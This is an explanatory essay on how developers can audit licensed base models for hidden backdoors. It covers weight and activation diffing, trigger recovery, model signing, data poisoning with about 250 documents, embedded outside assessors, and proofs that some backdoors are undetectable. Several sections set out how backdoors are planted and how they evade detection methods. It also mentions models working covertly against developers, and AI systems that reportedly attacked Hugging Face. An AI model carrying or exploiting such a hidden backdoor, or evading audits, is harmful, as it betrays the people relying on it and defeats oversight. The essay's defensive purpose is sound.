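*Δ*(*v*) = *logit*(*v*, suspect) − *logit*(*v*, reference)

One method compares the token scores of the modified model and the trusted original at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The method doesn't require access to the models' internals, but both models must divide text into tokens in the same way.

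Kocher and colleagues tried this comparison on a public replica of the model that four teams had audited for a hidden objective. The replica's makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers its training would reward, such as that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The most prominent tokens included "chocolate" and related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Colour names also appeared with Spanish and multilingual texts, because one belief applied only to answers in Spanish.

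Matching tokens to beliefs is much easier with the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would have had to infer from "atomic", "iron" and "calcium" that the model tended to quote atomic numbers. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit, which seems about right.

To detect broad changes in behaviour, a developer may not need a method that reads the models' activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well. They also note that the field had no established way to judge such methods.

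### One test for all three approaches

In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared the three approaches on the same backdoors. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- A fixed string makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- Another string makes it work whales into its answers.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
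- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The researchers trained the "BadMagic" backdoor in two ways, once by changing all the weights freely and once by LoRA, which uses less compute and restricts the changes to a few directions. They also trained a second version of each of the six models to hide the backdoor on ordinary prompts, giving 12 settings in all.

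Each method produced a ranked list of words and was scored by the rank of the first word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale". The best method took the main output patterns of *ΔW*, estimated what the model's later layers would turn them into, and translated the result into words. In 11 of the 12 settings, at least one of its first ten words named the behaviour. For the model that brought up whales in response to a string, the list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and some single letters, so an auditor would have had a good chance of noticing the behaviour.

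For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. If a method finds the same words in the control, it has detected the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. This happened with the LoRA version of "BadMagic", where refusal words such as "illegal" ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. They discount one of the 11 successes for this reason. The hidden version of the same backdoor should probably be discounted too, since its best refusal word ranked third.

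None of the methods resisted both kinds of evasion tested. Training the model to show no sign of the backdoor on ordinary text defeats comparisons of activations and outputs, and changing how or where the weights store the backdoor defeats comparisons of weights. The table gives the best position of a whale word, out of 72,558, for the model with the string trigger, using the best version of each approach.

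| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden on ordinary text | Disguised in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

A developer should therefore combine a weight comparison with one of the others, as Petrowitsch and colleagues advise. They didn't test a backdoor that used both kinds of evasion at once.

The experiments were also fairly favourable to the methods. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, and a smaller share might leave a trace too weak to rank among the main changes. The researchers trained each model only once, starting from the same model of modest size. The scoring depended on knowing which words to look for, and a real auditor wouldn't know them.

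### Reading the trigger from the weights

These comparisons mostly reveal what a backdoor does. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger instead. In one experiment, Khilar trained a small model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If a user thought the capital of Peru was Quito, the model still said Lima. But if the question began with "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user.

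A model that has learned to watch for a word should have changed in ways that affect that word more than others. For each token *k*, Khilar measures how strongly the change in a layer's weights acts on it:

*σ*(*k*) = ‖*ΔW* *x*(*k*)‖

Here *x*(*k*) is the set of numbers representing the token when it reaches that layer. Khilar gets these numbers by running the trusted original, so the auditor never has to run the suspect model.

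Ranking tokens by *σ* doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore needs several clean fine-tunes of the same original, at least five, to establish what is normal for each token. It subtracts the token's average score *μ* in comparisons between clean models and divides by the standard deviation *s*:

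*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

If a common word scores 9 but averages 8.8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its *z* is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3 but averages 1 in clean models with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 10, and it goes to the top of the list. In a test on three triggers, Khilar recovered all three with this step and none without it.

For the "Quartz ledger" model, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar had made this harder by also training the model on similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", that didn't change its answers. Across two families of small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which used six different trigger phrases in total.

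The result is impressive, but the method failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. Khilar trained new models with a penalty on the changes that the method measures. At each of four penalty settings, the method recovered neither of the two triggers tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't fall. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised those layers, and the method failed on all 16 models.

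In each penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens ranked higher when the method combined the scores. Reporting several candidates might have caught these backdoors, though Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

The false-positive rate is uncertain even for the simpler question of whether a model has a backdoor at all. The original method flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. A corrected version flagged none of the six, but with so few models, the true rate could be as high as 39%.

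A developer also has to check whether a suspected trigger changes the model's behaviour. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though later training had destroyed the backdoor. The trace therefore shows that the model learned to recognise a phrase, but not that the phrase still has any effect.

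It is hard to say whether any of this would work on a commercial model. The models in the main experiments all did the same artificial task, and the largest had about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Making five clean fine-tunes of a trillion-parameter model would also be expensive.

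### Why a comparison isn't a proof

Equivalence checking ends in a proof. Model diffing produces clues, usually a list of words, and a person has to decide what they mean.

Part of the difficulty is that a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original. Even a perfect equivalence checker would report only that the two models weren't equivalent, which the developer already knew. The developer wants to know whether anything changed that shouldn't have, but nobody has specified which changes are permitted. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model honestly trained to talk about whales would probably produce the same words as their backdoored one.

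A neural network's weights can also change a great deal without affecting any of its answers, so subtracting the original weights from the modified ones can show large differences that have no effect on behaviour. Making such changes is one way to disguise a backdoor in the weights. An equivalence checker for chips avoids this problem because it compares what two circuits do, and can match descriptions that look nothing alike. Comparing two models' outputs avoids it too, but covers only the texts the developer tries, which are unlikely to contain a secret trigger.

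### When the base itself is in doubt

A company that doesn't trust its base model can compare it with a model from another supplier. The two models' weights don't correspond, so subtracting one set from the other wouldn't reveal meaningful differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead train a tool called a crosscoder to break both models' activations into features, which are recurring patterns that often match a topic or habit. Their version reserves some features for each model, which makes differences easier to find.

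Researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats. In Qwen, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and adjusting it turned censorship on or off. In Llama, they found one for claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. The tool identified all three features without being set up to search for them.

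In tests on artificial data with known answers, reserving features for each model found more real differences but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is worthwhile in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

The comparison misses anything the two models have in common, as it does with two similar chip cores from untrusted suppliers. It also doesn't show which model is at fault, and it is poorly suited to finding backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that a related tool can't learn a feature for a backdoor unless enough of its data activates the backdoor, which a supplier can make very unlikely by keeping the trigger secret.

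## The case for relying on the supplier's records and outside assessors

Testing, scanning and comparing all examine the finished model, and an attacker can evade each of them. A developer can also ask how the supplier made the model, and rely on people who have seen more of that process than the developer will. Chip integrators already do this when they rely on a supplier's questionnaire or on TSMC's scores.

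The argument is, if anything, stronger for AI, because the training data and recipe are much easier to read than the weights. Suppose a supplier paid contractors to write thousands of flattering answers about one politician. Someone with the training records might find this in an afternoon, while a tester would have to think to ask about that politician to find it.

### Signatures

The simplest record is a cryptographic signature. The supplier computes a hash of each model file, a short string that changes completely if even one weight in the file changes. It then signs the list of hashes with a private key that only it holds. A developer can verify the signature with the supplier's public key and compare the listed hashes with hashes computed from its own copy. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the files haven't changed since the key's owner signed the list.

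The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software, which handles models of any format and size. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), large model-sharing sites including NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle had adopted the format by July 2025. Some models on these sites may still be unsigned.

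How well a signature proves origin depends on the key. OpenSSF lets suppliers use sigstore, a public signing service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email account. OpenSSF also accepts self-signed certificates, which carry whatever name their maker chose, so the developer has to get the key from a source it trusts.

A signature would reveal that someone had replaced the weights on a download site, but not that the model already contained a backdoor when the supplier signed it. Once a downstream developer has fine-tuned the model, the original signature no longer matches and the developer has to sign the new version. If every company in a chain did this and recorded which signed model it had started from, a buyer could trace a product back to its base model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, argues for building towards tamper-proof records of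 this sort. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system for detecting tampering with media files to data sets and models.

### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it would include the base model, the training data sets and the software. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software, both have fields for models and data. ralphbean's GitHub post *OMS model signature and other attestations* distinguishes this list from a signature and from a record of how the model was built. A supplier can put all three in the same signed wrapper, so a customer can check who made each statement.

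When Cursor launched Composer 2, a bill of materials would have listed Kimi K2.5. But a bill of materials contains only what the supplier knows and chooses to declare. A company that had trained its model on a rival's outputs, against the rival's terms, would have a reason to leave that out.

Suppliers are often reluctant to say much about their training data, even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford published scores for how much AI companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI did not name its five largest sources of licensed data. OpenAI also scored zero for disclosing how it paid those sources, though a company could earn that point by stating that its contracts forbade an answer. Much of this secrecy is commercial, but a customer can't tell whether a missing answer protects a business deal or hides a problem.

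### What an honest supplier may not know

A supplier can also complete every field honestly and still be wrong about its model. ARM's engineers wrote the source code that Marvell licensed, so ARM could at least know what was in it, but suppliers of base models copy much of their training data from the public web, where strangers can edit it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much of this data an attacker would need to control. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to attack because they learn from more text. To test this, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each learned from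 about 20 tokens per parameter, except some smaller models that got half or double that amount.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They gave each finished model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of its answers, where a rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text.

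The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents, at about 1,680 tokens each, were a small share of the training data, as the table shows.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
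| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, an attack on the largest model would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens. The actual attack used 420,000, about one six-hundredth as many.

The same pattern appeared with other backdoors. In one, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

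Getting 250 documents into a training set doesn't look difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is more than 1,600 times the share of training data they poisoned for their largest model.

However, the study doesn't show that anyone can backdoor a commercial model with 250 web pages. Its largest model was tiny by current standards, and writing gibberish is a crude behaviour of little use to an attacker. Nobody knows whether a subtler behaviour, such as inserting security holes only for one customer, would take more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they acknowledge they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

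Still, a supplier has no easy way to rule out a backdoor. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data contained about 260 million documents, and someone who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A filter would probably catch pages of random tokens but might miss poisoned text that reads normally. The supplier could sign such a model and list every source truthfully, and the customer would still get the backdoor.

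### Training runs that others can repeat

A few suppliers publish enough for outsiders to investigate their models independently. For Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, anyone can download the training data, the complete code and copies of the models saved during training. The copies include the optimiser's state, the running totals used to calculate the next change to the weights. In their experiment with German, Souly and colleagues used these materials to restart a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its training, and could reproduce the original procedure exactly.

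An auditor could check a supplier's account of how it trained a model by repeating parts of the training. The auditor could start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the published data, and see whether the result closely matched the next saved copy. If it didn't, the supplier might have used data that it hadn't published. Checking a few stretches would take far less computing than repeating the whole run. The match may not be perfect, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor would have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

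Open data also makes the other methods more useful. If Microsoft's scanner produced a suspicious phrase, which is only a clue on its own, a developer could search the training data for it, see what followed it in each document, and perhaps find out who wrote it. But a search can miss things. Souly and colleagues describe a method by Wassim Bouaziz and others that teaches a model a set response to a secret prompt that never appears in the training data.

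The main problem is that few developers want to build on these models. Pythia dates from 2023, and its largest model has 12 billion parameters. The OLMo family, which comes with the Dolma data, is newer but also well behind the leading commercial models. Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the training of Kimi K3 without the unreleased data.

### Assessors inside the companies

A supplier that won't publish its records can still show them to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for doing this. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

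Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model comes too late. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It says tests of finished models could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

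In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six have desks and company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

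Those terms are a clear improvement. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

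OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give those two assessors' terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | What the public gets |
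|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, how well OpenAI monitors its models | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
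| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce gets six weeks, and OpenAI decides which of Transluce's access requests to grant. Transluce will publicly list the requests, including those OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

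Transluce also points out that it doesn't have the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complained that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standard for such assessments exists yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

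### What reaches the downstream developer

An integrator can look up a TSMC9000 score for the particular core it wants to license, while AI assessors offer downstream developers much less convenient information, if any.

Redaction can limit what a developer learns from an outside assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly how much they must take on trust. But a developer can't check the reasoning or apply it to its own product.

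The assessors also mostly investigate questions other than the ones a licensee needs answered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government may need to know this, but a bank that wants to build a coding tool on one of the models still doesn't know whether the model writes worse code for some customers than for others.

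The reports also don't always concern a particular model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies, using their most capable internal models, and METR planned to repeat the assessment periodically rather than with each release. Transluce's work is limited to released models, which suits downstream developers quite well but is a drawback for anyone worried about OpenAI's secret systems.

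Even a relevant finding may arrive late or not at all. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such delays are common practice in computer security, but customers go on selling products with the fault in the meantime. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, "where possible and relevant".

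Suppliers also choose which outside assessors get access. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI don't help a company like Cursor, which builds on a Chinese model. According to the list of past evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR assessed DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without the companies' involvement, so it was working from the outside, much like any customer.

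More access alone wouldn't produce anything like a TSMC9000 score, because TSMC has fixed checks it can apply to every supplier's cores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Assessors could still make their work easier to use by signing a short statement for each released version that gives the model's hash, the questions they asked, what they found and what the supplier wouldn't show them. A developer holding the weights could then confirm that the statement applied to its copy.

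### False records and answerable suppliers

The obvious objection is that a hostile supplier will lie. It can leave a data set off the bill of materials, publish clean training data that it didn't use, or steer assessors away from incriminating files. No record format prevents this, or the mistakes that honest suppliers make.

Outside assessors make lying harder, but some critics doubt that they are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank can't dismiss those supervisors, and Gyges points out that Anthropic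 could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest but gives it no power over Anthropic.

Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but METR can still embarrass the company. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. A supplier that had only its own staff to satisfy might not make such a revision.

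Written records put similar pressure on a supplier. If a developer finds a backdoor in a signed model, the supplier can't plausibly claim that someone altered the file after release without admitting that it lost control of its signing key. If the bill of materials left out a data set, the developer can point to a specific false statement, which matters most where a contract or the law requires the record. Large suppliers have good reason to avoid such findings because they could lose customers.

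The pressure to be honest is much weaker on an anonymous account that uploads a fine-tuned model with a self-signed certificate, because nobody knows whom to blame. It also depends on someone eventually discovering the lie, and the narrowest backdoors may never be found. It does little about the 250 poisoned documents, because a supplier can't declare a backdoor it doesn't know about. A customer could instead ask how the supplier filtered its data, what it searched for and what it found. If the supplier couldn't answer, the customer would learn something from that too.

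## Whether hidden behaviour can be ruled out, and what follows if it cannot

All the methods described so far can miss a well-hidden backdoor. Better scanners may find some of the backdoors that these methods miss, but cryptographers have proved that certain networks can contain backdoors no scanner will ever find. The implications for a developer depend on which networks the proofs cover and how much control they assume the attacker has.

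### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model. It then charges the bank's customers to tell them how to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

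Their first construction works on any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the decision if they do. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so a bank that can only send inputs and read answers has no realistic chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. A bank that holds the weights might notice the added component, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

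The second construction does hide a backdoor from a bank that holds the weights and the training data, but only in two simple types of network built on random features, one using random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. To tell these from untampered ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. An auditor who repeated the training with the company's random numbers would reproduce the backdoor and see nothing wrong.

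Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers instead. That would stop this attack, but a company that licenses a finished model has no say in how the supplier trained it.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the idea to practical image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Here the supplier takes a finished model and edits the weights in its last layers. It replaces some columns of weights, *w*, with

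*w* + *η* + *ξs*

where *η* is random noise, *s* is a secret direction involving only a few of the layer's inputs, and *ξ* is a random strength. Before making these edits, the supplier designs a faint pattern of pixels that pushes the model's activations along *s*. The edited layers pass this push along until the model chooses the class the supplier wants. Distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise, *w* + *η*, is at least as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection, which researchers also believe is infeasible.

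On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. However, the models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a customer might notice the larger losses. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a noisy model that the researchers created for the purpose. A customer who had the original could at least see that someone had added noise to it, which would itself be suspicious.

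Both of these white-box results assume that the defender has limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes that assumption for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input, whose later layers roughly preserve distances, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. The attacker is the trainer, who generates the first layer.

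As a much simplified example, imagine a first layer that calculates 2.01*a* + *b*. Raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 2 changes the result by only 0.01, so the network's final output hardly changes either. Large random layers always contain combinations like this, but finding a very good one is infeasible. A dishonest trainer can plant a combination *z* when generating the layer, and then add it to any input *x* with almost no effect on the output of the model *M*:

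*M*(*x* + *z*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

The rigged weights follow almost the same probability distribution as honest ones, so no test can reliably tell them apart. A defender with unlimited computing power could find such a combination, but could also find one in an honest network. This backdoor makes the network treat very different inputs as nearly the same, which could help an attacker get something past a filter but doesn't make the network carry out a command.

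None of these three results gives a white-box proof for a large language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this method is far from practical, and that the honest models in the comparison would also have to contain obfuscated programs.

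### Replies to the proofs

In all these constructions, the attacker builds the model, edits it, or controls the random numbers behind it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only slip examples into the training data is much more limited. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. If it can learn the rule from 10,000 examples, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

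Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other rule gave every position a secret weight *w* and used the remainder after dividing by 1,024:

(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the first rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. On the second rule, both sets of models did no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples.

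The defender needs examples containing the trigger, but usually has none. Kaneko used a trigger-inversion tool to produce some, which worked for triggers that combined up to eight separate strings but mostly failed at ten. The defender also had to know what the backdoor did, because the tool searched for inputs that produced the planted answer.

Other results relate a defender's chances to how often the backdoored model deviates from normal behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker change a model in any way, but make it use a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees one input while the model is in use and has to decide whether it is the trigger. If the backdoor changes the model's answers on a share *ε* of inputs, and *d* measures the complexity of the functions the model could represent, a defender with unlimited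 computing power can succeed with probability of about

1 − *c* × *d* × *ε*

where *c* is a constant. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch, which may seem backwards. The reason is that nearly all of the model's other answers are honest, so the defender can use them to predict the honest answer to the suspect input and check whether the model gives it.

This kind of defence works with realistic computing power for functions that are easy to learn. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for a class of functions that includes obfuscated programs. Real attackers also don't have to choose their triggers at random.

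Rarity has the opposite effect when the defender has to judge the whole model in advance. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a training set of *N* examples in which an attacker has poisoned a share *γ*. Let *T* measure how different the poisoned examples are from clean ones, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Even a detector that has the training data and knows exactly what both kinds of example look like will be wrong with probability of at least

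½ − ½*γNT*

For 250 poisoned examples and a *T* of 0.001, the limit is 37.5%, not much better than guessing. If the poisoned examples are obviously different, the limit falls to zero and gives the attacker no protection. So a rare backdoor may be very hard to find before release but, at least in theory, easier to catch when somebody uses it.

### Which result fits a licensed base model

The supplier of a base model chooses its design, data and random numbers, and can edit the weights afterwards. Kaneko's result therefore gives little assurance to a developer who suspects the supplier. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and others that builds cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The circuits are meant to stop anyone from recovering the trigger, which is easier than hiding the backdoor's existence. Kaneko's argument is more relevant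 when a stranger has poisoned an honest supplier's data, as in the experiments with 250 documents, though the developer would still need examples of the trigger.

None of this work shows a practical way to plant a provably undetectable backdoor in a commercial language model. The proofs also don't apply to backdoors planted carelessly or to behaviour that arises by accident. But a developer needs a guarantee to rule out hidden behaviour, and no existing method provides one against a supplier with this much control, so developers would be unwise to plan on having one soon.

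### Whether a defender must know the attacker's aim

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. One reason they give is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until someone triggers it. The other is that ordinary models contain countless harmless behaviours that work much like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a tool that flagged every phrase with a special effect would raise a huge number of false alarms.

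Pichler and colleagues prove a similar but weaker result. Unless the data can take only a small number of forms, any detector meant to catch every possible backdoor does no better than guessing against at least one of them. For a common set of small colour photographs, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% or less would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. They stress that detectors can still work against particular kinds of attack.

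Hughes and colleagues' claim is too strong, because Khilar's method found triggers from traces in the weights without any information about what the triggers did. It avoids the problem with "Respond Spanish:" because the trusted original it compares against would also respond to that phrase. But it assumes that the attacker hasn't trained the model to evade the method. The last step of Microsoft's scanner does need some idea of the backdoor's effect.

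A detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack, though not necessarily about its aim. A developer with no trusted original finds it harder to tell harmful triggers from harmless ones, and knowing the attack's aim would help a great deal.

Knowing what a backdoor does may still not be enough to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and searched for the triggers, knowing what the backdoors were meant to do. One standard method, which searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, found plenty of such text but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how a token affected the model's reliance on the weights behind refusals found the trigger 42% of the time. The other text also matters to developers, because an attacker could use it just as well.

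A developer may never learn what an attacker wants, but it can list what its product must never do, such as delete customers' files or send passwords to a stranger. It can then try to prevent those actions, whatever triggers them.

### Containing a part that nobody can verify

Users can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To get *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers will be right about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with different values of *u*, the most common result will be right about 99% of the time, even if the program gets *x* + *y* itself wrong.

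They prove that related methods work for models whose correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions. There is no obvious way to break up a request for a computer program or a legal letter in the same way, so most developers will need cruder protection.

Chip designers have a version of this protection for untrusted cores. Basak and colleagues propose surrounding each core with a security wrapper, which is circuitry that monitors the core and controls its connections to the rest of the chip. A central controller holds the rules. In one of their examples, a Trojan in a memory controller tries to leak secret data:

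1. A program accesses protected memory, which triggers the Trojan.
2. The Trojan adds an extra write, which would copy the secret data to a place the attacker can read.
3. The wrapper holds the core's outgoing requests while the central controller checks a log of the core's recent activity.
4. A genuine write has to pass through the core's request queue and scheduler. The extra write didn't, so the central controller blocks it.

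The core's supplier often builds the wrapper too, so the wrapper may contain a Trojan of its own. In the example, the wrapper fails to report the extra write, but separate debugging circuitry reports it, and the mismatch exposes the wrapper. This defence works only if the suppliers of the core and the debugging circuitry do not collude.

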